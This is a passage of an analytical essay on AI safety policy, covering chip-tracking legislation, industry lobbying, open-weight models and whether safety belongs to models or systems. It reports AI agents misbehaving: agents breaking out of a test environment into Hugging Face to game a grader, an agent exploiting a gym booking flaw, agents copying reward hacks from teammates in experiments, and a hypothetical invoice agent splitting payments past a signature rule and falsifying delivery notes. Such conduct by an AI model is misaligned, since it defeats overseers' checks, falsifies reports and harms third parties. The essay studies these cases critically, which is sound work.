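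The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic inspections, or certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, as alternatives to pings. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. If the department chose inspections, the law might not require any change to the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections are too weak, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

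Eight lawmakers introduced the House bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). By July 2026 senators were planning to add it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress was still considering it in early December. Some lawmakers think its chances of passing improved in November, after news of a relationship between Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). In the same article, a Reuters story, a former congressional staff member said Nvidia is considered the bill's biggest opponent.

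The industry's public objection is partly technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But three months earlier Nvidia had announced that it had developed software that could meet some of those requirements and that data-centre owners could choose to install, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, a phrase Rehman quotes from the committee's text.

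Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who helped to write the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives went further in private and told him chip tracking is feasible. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

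If Foster's account is right, it is strong evidence of commercial interest, because Nvidia's engineers knew how to do something that the association representing Nvidia told Congress might be impossible. However, Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only source for the conversation. The association also represents companies that may not have Nvidia's technology. And it is fair to call the check "untested", because a check that works for a willing customer could fail against a smuggler who has the chip and months to work on it.

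Interest is also present on the other side. GeoComply, which signed an industry letter in favour of the bill, sells location checks.

### Who holds the switch

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any built-in way to disable a chip. The statement cited the Clipper chip, part of a 1990s American scheme that would have given the government access to the keys for encrypted telephones. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and hardly anyone bought it. Nvidia also had customers to reassure, because Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it designed for China.

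The worry about kill switches had some basis. Before introducing the bill, Foster told Reuters that it should also stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper licence, but the bill left that out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. However, the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Neither version requires the kill switches that Reber's strongest argument opposes.

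A year after Reber's statement, Nvidia began selling Sentry, a monitor on a separate chip that can cut off an agent in milliseconds. Nvidia can fairly say this is different because the customer, not a government, decides whether to use it. Reber made the same distinction in 2025, accepting optional features that users control, such as software for finding a lost phone.

| Control | What it can do | Who decides to use it | Use against a smuggler |
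|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Isolate an agent | The customer | None |
| Nvidia's location software | Report where a chip is | The customer | Little, since a smuggler won't install it |
| Checks under the Chip Security Act | Confirm where a chip is | The US government | Some, depending on the method |
| Remote disabling | Stop a chip from working | A government or the manufacturer | Considerable, unless the smuggler defeats it |

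Customers are more likely to trust a chip's off switch if they control it themselves. A bank in Frankfurt would rather hold its own switch than depend on one held by the US government, and it might buy non-American chips if American ones came with a government-controlled switch.

Reber's main argument, the risk of hacking, largely applies to Sentry too, because an attacker who took it over could freeze a customer's agents no matter who was supposed to control it. The damage would be limited, since only customers who had chosen Sentry would be exposed and they could patch or remove it. A location check is safer still because it can't stop anything, although a leak could reveal where a company keeps its chips. The hacking argument against kill switches is therefore weak when applied to location checks.

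Customer control also limits which dangers a device can address. The firm with the invoice agent wants the agent stopped if it misbehaves, but a smuggler doesn't want to be found, and a lab racing its rivals may not want anyone to interrupt its training. A control works in those cases only if someone other than the owner operates it. Nvidia's distinction is therefore sound, but it also means that Sentry can't do the job of the law Nvidia opposes.

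### Limits on open-weight models

About 270 organisations signed the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which appears in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a model after releasing it and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses and respond.

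This is a good argument about software, because a defender who finds a flaw can usually fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, which the letter doesn't mention, because a hospital with its own copy of a dangerous model can't fix its patients' vulnerability to a pathogen the way a developer fixes a software flaw.

The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could read the code. The Linux Foundation, another signatory, expands on this in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) and tells policymakers that a system's transparency matters, not its openness. The comparison only partly works, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that can't be read like source code. Researchers who download them still have to discover why the model behaves as it does. But they can run experiments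 that aren't possible with a closed model, such as retraining it, and this does help model-level safety.

Some of the letter's requests would help vendors directly. The first is for policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would presumably bring more business to companies that sell or rent chips.

Commercial interest explains why Nvidia signed the letter and Anthropic didn't, but not why OpenAI signed. AMD, Intel and Amazon also signed, as one would expect of companies that sell computing power. But Oracle, which rents out computing power, and Qualcomm, whose chips could run open models on phones, did not. These absences are weak evidence, since a company may not have been asked to sign, or its lawyers may not have reviewed the letter in time.

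Google and OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, signed the letter during the weekend after it came out, according to Axios. Signing may have required little change from them, since both already release some open-weight models and the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing their best ones. It even recommends keeping the most capable models for the hardest problems, which suits companies that sell such models. But it also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as a legitimate technique. Sellers of closed models have the most to lose from distillation, so commercial interest doesn't easily explain why these two signed.

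### Slowing frontier development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. This is probably the letter that Ezra Klein raised with Jensen Huang in September, when it had more than 1,300 signatures. Such tools would have to let countries check how others were using their chips, so a dispute about chip smuggling also bears on whether anyone could verify a slowdown.

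Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, but Huang rejected it. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments, third-party testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

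A lab's commercial interest can favour a slowdown if its rivals join in, but a chip maker's hardly ever does. Suppose two labs each spend $50 billion a year on computing for training, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $30 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $20 billion, while their suppliers lose $40 billion in sales. In practice, labs couldn't save the money at once because they have signed long contracts.

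Amodei's specific proposals would probably cost chip makers much less than that. If a lab produced a much stronger model once a year, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 15 months at most. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working, older models could stay in use, and the lab could rent the new model to customers in the meantime. Outside testing also needs computing power. Chip makers would have most reason to fear the power to block training, though its effect would depend on how often a government used it.

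Expertise could also explain the split. People who train the most capable models see dangerous behaviour before anyone else, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it wasn't building frontier models. Huang may be less worried because he sees less of that behaviour. Events explain the split less well, since the labs and Nvidia had all seen the same break-ins.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that established labs want strict rules because newcomers couldn't afford to follow them. Anthropic might well benefit this way, but a company that only wanted to keep out small competitors would have little reason to invite government evaluators into its offices.

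### Two studies of corporate capture

Sacks was using the classic meaning of regulatory capture, in which companies seek strict rules to protect themselves from competition. Researchers now use the term more broadly, for any policy that goes against the public interest because of an industry's influence, which can include weak rules or no rules.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

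| Form of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. Most also thought regulatory capture hadn't yet happened in American AI policy.

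The count of 15 shows that people who follow AI policy professionally recognise agenda-setting when it is presented in a list, but it doesn't measure how much companies change the agenda. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, and they didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The study also provides little evidence about chip makers, because the experts talked mainly about trade associations and companies that build or deploy AI.

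Some of the interviewed experts' remarks fit the later dispute over chips. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they know more about them than lawmakers do. Another expert considered the appearance of an industry consensus the biggest channel of influence, and two others said that large companies can have more say over what their associations do. The Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility could have influenced lawmakers in all of these ways, but the interviews took place more than a year before the bill existed.

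*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The list of mechanisms was drawn from earlier research, media reports and months of weekly meetings among experts. Claims that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

Two people read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped cases they couldn't agree on. This is a respectable method, but their initial disagreement shows how much the choice of mechanisms depends on the reader.

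The choice of articles matters even more. The researchers took 25 from a set that the experts had collected because they covered regulation and attempts to influence it. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. With a gap this large, the totals reflect which articles the researchers read more than how common lobbying is.

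Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how far capture has gone or what causes it. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Apple in "Big AI", along with OpenAI and Anthropic, but don't give separate results for each company, so readers can't tell whether vendors behave differently from labs. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, before the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's agent-safety products.

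### What lobbying records show

Public records give a rough idea of the scale of lobbying. An analysis that Wei and colleagues cite found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that companies and industry groups had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Both industry figures cover all companies with an interest in AI, including banks and retailers that only use it.

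American lobbyists must report their clients, their fees and the bills they discuss, but not whether they spoke for or against a bill. They report one quarterly total for each client, covering all issues. The filings therefore can't show how much Nvidia spent opposing location checks, or whether Microsoft spent anything on them.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a campaign to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. It totaled nearly $10.5 million, which Nvidia takes in about every twelve minutes at its current rate of sales. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct the campaign through the association. Because the campaign was about access to the Chinese market, it doesn't measure lobbying against AI safety rules. It does show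 that a senior Nvidia executive helped direct lobbying by the association that told Congress chip tracking might be infeasible.

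## Is safety a property of the model or of the system around it?

A vendor can profit from the idea that safety depends on the system around a model and still be right. Engineers with no AI products to sell reached a similar view by studying chemical plants and crashed spacecraft. Their argument is stronger than the vendors' and less convenient for vendors.

### Valves, spacecraft and invoices

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known defender of the view that safety is a property of the whole system. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) starts by separating reliability from safety. A valve is reliable if it does what its specification requires, which an engineer can test on a bench. A bench test can't show whether the valve is safe, because that depends on what flows through it and what it is connected to. Similarly, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in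 a crowded shopping mall, but it is less safe in the mall. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole, as the shape of an apple does not exist in its individual cells.

Accidents can happen even when every part works. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated the signals as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. More reliable legs or software wouldn't have prevented the crash. Leveson proposes writing down constraints that the whole system must satisfy, such as keeping the engines on until touchdown, and then finding controls that enforce them. A control can be a physical device, a program, a procedure, a manager or a law.

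The invoice agent's split payment closely resembles this. The payment tool and the runtime both worked as specified, but nothing enforced the constraint that no supplier should get more than $10,000 for one invoice without a signature. The comparison with the landing legs is imperfect, because the agent knew about the signature rule and found a way around it.

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), using the example of software that predicts crime. Developers can correct the statistical bias in its outputs, but if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next version, creating a loop that developers cannot break by changing the model alone.

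In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the *International AI Safety Report* for defining an AI system's safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability. A highly accurate face-recognition program can be very dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. A weather model can be wrong quite often without endangering a flight, because pilots get new measurements and train for surprises. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since safety requirements come from a particular use. The paper suggests that simpler, specialised models would often be better for safety-critical work.

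That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Leveson's principle implies that no test of a model alone can show it will be safe in every use, but not that such tests are uninformative. An engineer can reject a valve that cracks under ordinary pressure before knowing which plant it is for. Leveson's method also depends on constraining how components behave. Testing a model alone can measure at least part of its tendency to break rules.

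### What the model can't see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a related argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024). The text of a phishing email is usually ordinary. It mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. Developers could guarantee that a model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails at all. A propagandist can likewise ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be placed where attacks arrive. Examples include email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which have improved over a couple of decades.

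*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) and O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), differ less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents and to models that cheat to meet their goals. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they don't think aligning models is useless. O'Keefe says that some interventions belong at the model and others around it, and that blanket statements against either don't help.

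Their argument has also become somewhat weaker since 2024, because it relies on the model lacking context. A chatbot that writes one email has no information about what will be attached to it, but an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has information about the whole fraud, and its developers can reasonably expect it to refuse. The argument still holds when someone divides the job among several agents.

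### Two meanings of "system"

Vendors and safety engineers both say that safety belongs to the system, but they usually mean different things by "system". The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* uses the word narrowly, to mean the software around the model. Its example is an app whose code allows only two answers, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside is. Nvidia also means software when it ranks infrastructure controls above behavioural ones, as does Amazon when it recommends a box around the agent.

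The hot-dog app's guarantee is real, but it is strong because the app does so little. The invoice agent has to write to suppliers and move money. Each ability that makes the agent more useful also adds possible actions that somebody has to judge, and a program can't reduce those actions to two harmless answers.

Leveson and Dobbe use "system" more broadly, to include people, organisations and laws. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020), for example, treats a hospital's infection procedures as engineered parts of the system, just like its pacemakers. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place. Leveson notes that managers had turned off a refrigeration unit to save money, raised the threshold of a temperature alarm from 11 to 20 degrees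 to match, and halved the maintenance and operating staff. An audit two years earlier had found many of the faults, but nobody had made the changes it recommended.

Dobbe criticizes the *International AI Safety Report* partly for using the narrow meaning of "system". The report defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, and left out the people who use it. Someone working from that definition will think of improving the filter, but may not think of training the staff or banning a use.

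The wide meaning also covers vendors and the risks that model researchers fear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's accident model to look for ways that people could lose control of AI. Dobbe (2022) says that hazard analysis should include the cloud platforms on which firms build AI, because when a vendor bundles many services together, its customers may be unable to specify end-to-end safety requirements. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) add the developer's own working process to the analysis. Someone who followed this advice would ask whether the invoice firm should get its processors, runtime and guardrails from one supplier, and whether the supplier had left enough time for testing before the launch.

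Leveson's principle therefore also applies to vendors' safety products. A runtime is a component, so calling it safe, like calling a valve safe, means little until someone specifies where it will be used. A full analysis might even conclude that the firm shouldn't use an agent to pay invoices. Dobbe considers that possibility an advantage of the method, but a company that sells computing is unlikely to advertise it.

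### Where the model matters most

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but not its reasons for taking them. The invoice agent needs permission to make payments, and any such permission can be used to do harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, describe an everyday case from Australia. A man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested the flaw by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The gym should have checked who was cancelling, but a sandbox on the man's own computer would probably have allowed the request, since the agent had to contact the booking service to do its job.

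An agent doesn't need permissions to give advice. Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent whether an unfamiliar supplier is trustworthy, and it says yes because that will clear the backlog. The manager then makes the payment personally. A filter could stop the answer only if it had information that the supplier was dubious, and the runtime has only the text of the answer.

System-level controls also offer little protection from whoever runs the system, because that person sets them. A lab sets its own limits when it tests a model before release, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses what controls to put around it, and a criminal may use none. The break-in also exposes a difficulty in treating an agent like a valve, which stays in its plant. Once the agents had left the test environment, an analysis of that environment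 no longer described the system they were in.

Some dangers come from what a model can do wherever it runs, such as guiding someone through making a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2024 that the information was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering. The first two points could become outdated as models grow more capable, but the third is harder to answer. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) proposes hard limits on what a model can be made to do, imposed through its training data, changes to the trained model, and filters around it. Only the first two kinds of limit remain in a copy of the model. Each of the three fails in its own way, so the paper recommends combining them. It describes knowledge with both good and bad uses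 as an open problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out what attackers could do with the newest models, as an early warning. This testing is mostly about the model, and it has to happen before anyone knows all the ways the model will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this work "upstream" safety. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" work, which assesses, for example, a self-driving car for certain roads, speeds and weather. The upstream and downstream groups disagree less once it is clear that they are assessing different things at different times.

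### Safety or security

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that most of what labs and lawmakers call AI safety is really security. Lin and colleagues separated the two by intent, but Singhal relies on three other differences. In Singhal's account, safety work compares risk with what society will tolerate, while security work compares behaviour with a policy that its owner wrote. Safety covers the whole system, including people and their foreseeable misuse of it, while security protects a boundary, often around a single part. Safety work can also pause once the remaining risk is tolerable, but security work can't because adversaries keep adapting.

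Under a typical lab framework, the lab chooses which risks to cover, sets the danger thresholds, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Singhal's "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because developers have installed a conscience in its most visible component. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work, but denies that they are sufficient.

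This argument applies to vendors' own products at least as well as to the labs, against whom vendors might like to quote it. A runtime enforces a policy that the customer writes, guards a boundary around one program, and succeeds if the agent stays inside. In Singhal's example, a gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society where nobody gets shot owes that to laws, training, liability and norms.

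Singhal is more persuasive about responsibility than about causes. People produce the data and rankings that models learn from, and people deploy the models, so Singhal argues that saying a model "went rogue" blames a machine for a gap in human judgement. That may be the right approach for a court. But Singhal also accepts that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated. Finding out when this happens requires research on the model itself, which dividing blame more accurately can't replace.

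Singhal also relies on Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems and that added safeguards create new ways to fail. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, had already replied that Perrow considered only one engineering solution, redundancy. The most cost-effective methods often make a system simpler. For instance, the firm could take away the invoice agent's right to change suppliers' bank details, which removes a danger without adding software. Dulac and colleagues do agree with Singhal that engineers can inform a decision about how much risk is acceptable but can't settle it.

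### Using both levels

Lu and Bengio sort the failures behind the summer's incidents into ten types and assign two mainly to the model, five to the system and three to both. They say that each label marks where a failure mainly lies, not its only cause. The count also depends on how finely one divides the failures, so it doesn't prove that systems matter more.

The OpenAI case involved both the model and the system around it. About 1,200 agents used a package-installation service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Weak containment made this possible. But the agents had already found a shortcut to the secret codes that counted as correct answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that their results would look legitimate. The grader checked only the codes,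 so they didn't need the attack to pass. Better containment would have kept the agents in, but it wouldn't have changed what they were trying to do.

Anthropic's incidents allow a rough comparison between models. A configuration error had connected its test machines to the internet, though the agents had been told they were in a simulation. An older Claude model carried on in one incident after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped in another. The targets were different, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a better model can limit the damage when the system around it fails.

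Lu and Bengio propose putting a supervisory model inside a set of ordinary controls. The supervisor, based on a design called Scientist AI, would predict the consequences of an action without having goals of its own, and its training wouldn't reward it for any effect its predictions had on the world. The controls would then allow the action, block it or ask a person. For example, the supervisor might estimate that three payments of $9,000 to one supplier were probably a way around the signature rule, even if nobody had written a rule about totals.

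This would be very useful if the predictor were good enough, but Lu and Bengio describe a design and don't report testing it. Yoshua Bengio is also developing Scientist AI, so he, like the vendors, is recommending something he builds.

### Four ways for the invoice agent to fail

In the first failure, the fraudster's hidden text tells the agent to send payments to a new account. Training can teach a model to ignore instructions inside documents, and a guardrail will catch some of those that get through. A runtime that allows payments only to accounts on file will stop the fraud even if the model follows the hidden instructions. But honest suppliers change banks too, and a genuine letter can look just like a fraudulent one, so someone at the firm has to confirm the change by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had.

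Suppose a busy administrator gives an agent access to the payroll files because that is quicker than working out what the agent needs. A runtime that denies access by default is the right remedy. A well-behaved model might never open the files, but the firm would be relying on the model not to open them, and would have to do so again with every new version. The firm should also find out why one person could grant that much access.

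A habit of pleasing its grader is harder to catch from outside. Say that in training the model earned rewards whenever an automatic checker approved its work, and so became good at satisfying checkers. The firm has a checker too, which looks for a note that the goods have arrived. When the agent can't find a delivery record, it sometimes writes the note anyway. It has permission to write notes, so the runtime doesn't object. The firm could compare the notes with the warehouse's records if somebody thought of it, or it could audit a random 5 percent of invoices. If the agent has falsified *n* notes, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is

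1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The audit has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false note if there are 60, a 40 percent chance if there are ten, and a 5 percent chance if there is only one. It will probably expose a frequent habit but miss a rare one, and it is even less useful if the agent can tell which invoices the auditors will pick. The lab that trained the model is better placed to find and correct these habits, because it can test the model against many different checkers and then retrain it. But the lab may also miss some, since a model that is good at pleasing graders may also do well on the lab's tests.

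Finally, the firm might choose a bad policy. Suppose it treats any supplier with two invoice errors as a suspected fraudster and withholds payment until the supplier proves its innocence. The agent applies the rule perfectly, and several small suppliers run out of cash. Dobbe describes a far worse case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and lost their homes or cars. A sandbox would have enforced that policy. A model could object, and perhaps should, but an agent that quietly overrides its employer's rules creates another safety problem. The suppliers need a way to appeal, and somebody needs the authority to change the rule.

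| Failure | Can the model prevent it? | Can the software around it? | Can people, rules and law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent instruction in a document | Often | Usually, by paying only known accounts | Yes, by checking changes with the supplier |
| Excessive access | Only by not using it | Yes | Yes, by reviewing who grants access |
| Habit of pleasing its grader | Yes, if the lab finds it | Only if the records contradict the agent | Partly, through audits |
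| Badly chosen policy | It can object | No | Yes |

Vendors' products do best on the first two failures and have little to offer against the fourth.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Firms also run agents in teams, where one agent's behaviour can depend on what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents got programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions told them not to write code around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

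Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

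The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also says that cheating emerged spontaneously, since 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone's work. But a follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions that carelessly described the grading, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the sentence was removed and the agents had an empty team record.

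Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the label experiments provide, because Vaid assigned only the first cheater in each network. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

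This hazard is hard to assign to the model or the system alone. The weights of gpt-5.6-luna never changed, but almost none or almost all of its agents cheated, depending on a shared file. A lab that tested only single agents would have missed this. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and when shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So either a different model or a different shared file would have prevented the spread. The result doesn't show that one lab's models are generally more honest, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

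The usual system-level products wouldn't have helped much. Each agent worked in its own copy of the task and did only what its tools allowed, so a sandbox would have had nothing to block. The AI reviewer did better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. If it had also reviewed the copies, it would presumably have rejected most of them. That would protect the finished code, though the agents would still cheat.

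Vaid proposes changing how the work is organised. The system would mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and honest agents would give their warnings before the code is accepted. In one experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when the record already marked it as accepted. This is system safety in Leveson's wide sense, since somebody has to decide what "accepted" means and who can revoke that status.

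All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. But a similar pattern appeared in the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack. Lu and Bengio quote an agent that noted the exploit was out of bounds and then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." A firm with fifty invoice agents might keep a shared log that lists a split payment only as "paid". If Vaid's result carries over to invoice work, the other forty-nine agents could learn the trick from that entry, and whoever designed the log may never have thought of its wording as a safety decision.

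## Has safety work moved from models to systems, and did vendors move it?

Vendors released several system-level safety products between 2023 and 2026, and by 2026 the White House was asking AI companies to keep their models out of other people's systems. Published safety research was still mostly about models and didn't clearly shift toward systems, at least up to 2025, when the best counts end. Vendors wrote only a small share of that research, so any influence they had on the rest was probably indirect.

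### What the labs publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, read each title and abstract, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

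| Topic | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what a model computes internally | 19 |
| Robustness | Good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing it | 3 |
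| Honesty | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI with built-in guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | Building small misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Control | Limiting the harm from a model that may be misaligned | 0 |

Nearly all the work here is at the model level. Control is the topic closest to what Nvidia's OpenShell does, and Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three leading labs.

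However, the count was bound to favour models because it covered only research on developing AI safely. Delaney and colleagues left out work on systems already in use, on protecting models from theft, and on the settings in which AI operates, and much system-level work falls into these categories.

They also considered whether reputation, regulation or the prospect of more useful products gave companies a reason to do each kind of research. Human feedback makes products more useful because it turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. They expected companies to gain little extra incentive to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. Control had no papers either, but they left it off that list, which implies that they expected companies to become more interested in it. Labs sell agents, and customers will pay more for an agent that somebody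 can restrain, so labs had a reason to move towards control even without prompting from vendors.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at the same three labs, at Meta or Microsoft, or at one of six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

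The companies' safety papers were mostly, and increasingly, about alignment and testing. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias. Only four of the 1,178 papers dealt with moderation and filtering, and the companies had published very little on the safety of agents.

Strauss and colleagues mainly complain that companies neglect what happens after release. They searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety papers, for words connected with risky uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4 percent of corporate papers and 6 percent of academic ones contained them. Because the gap is small, commercial incentives can't be the main reason for the neglect unless they affect universities almost as much.

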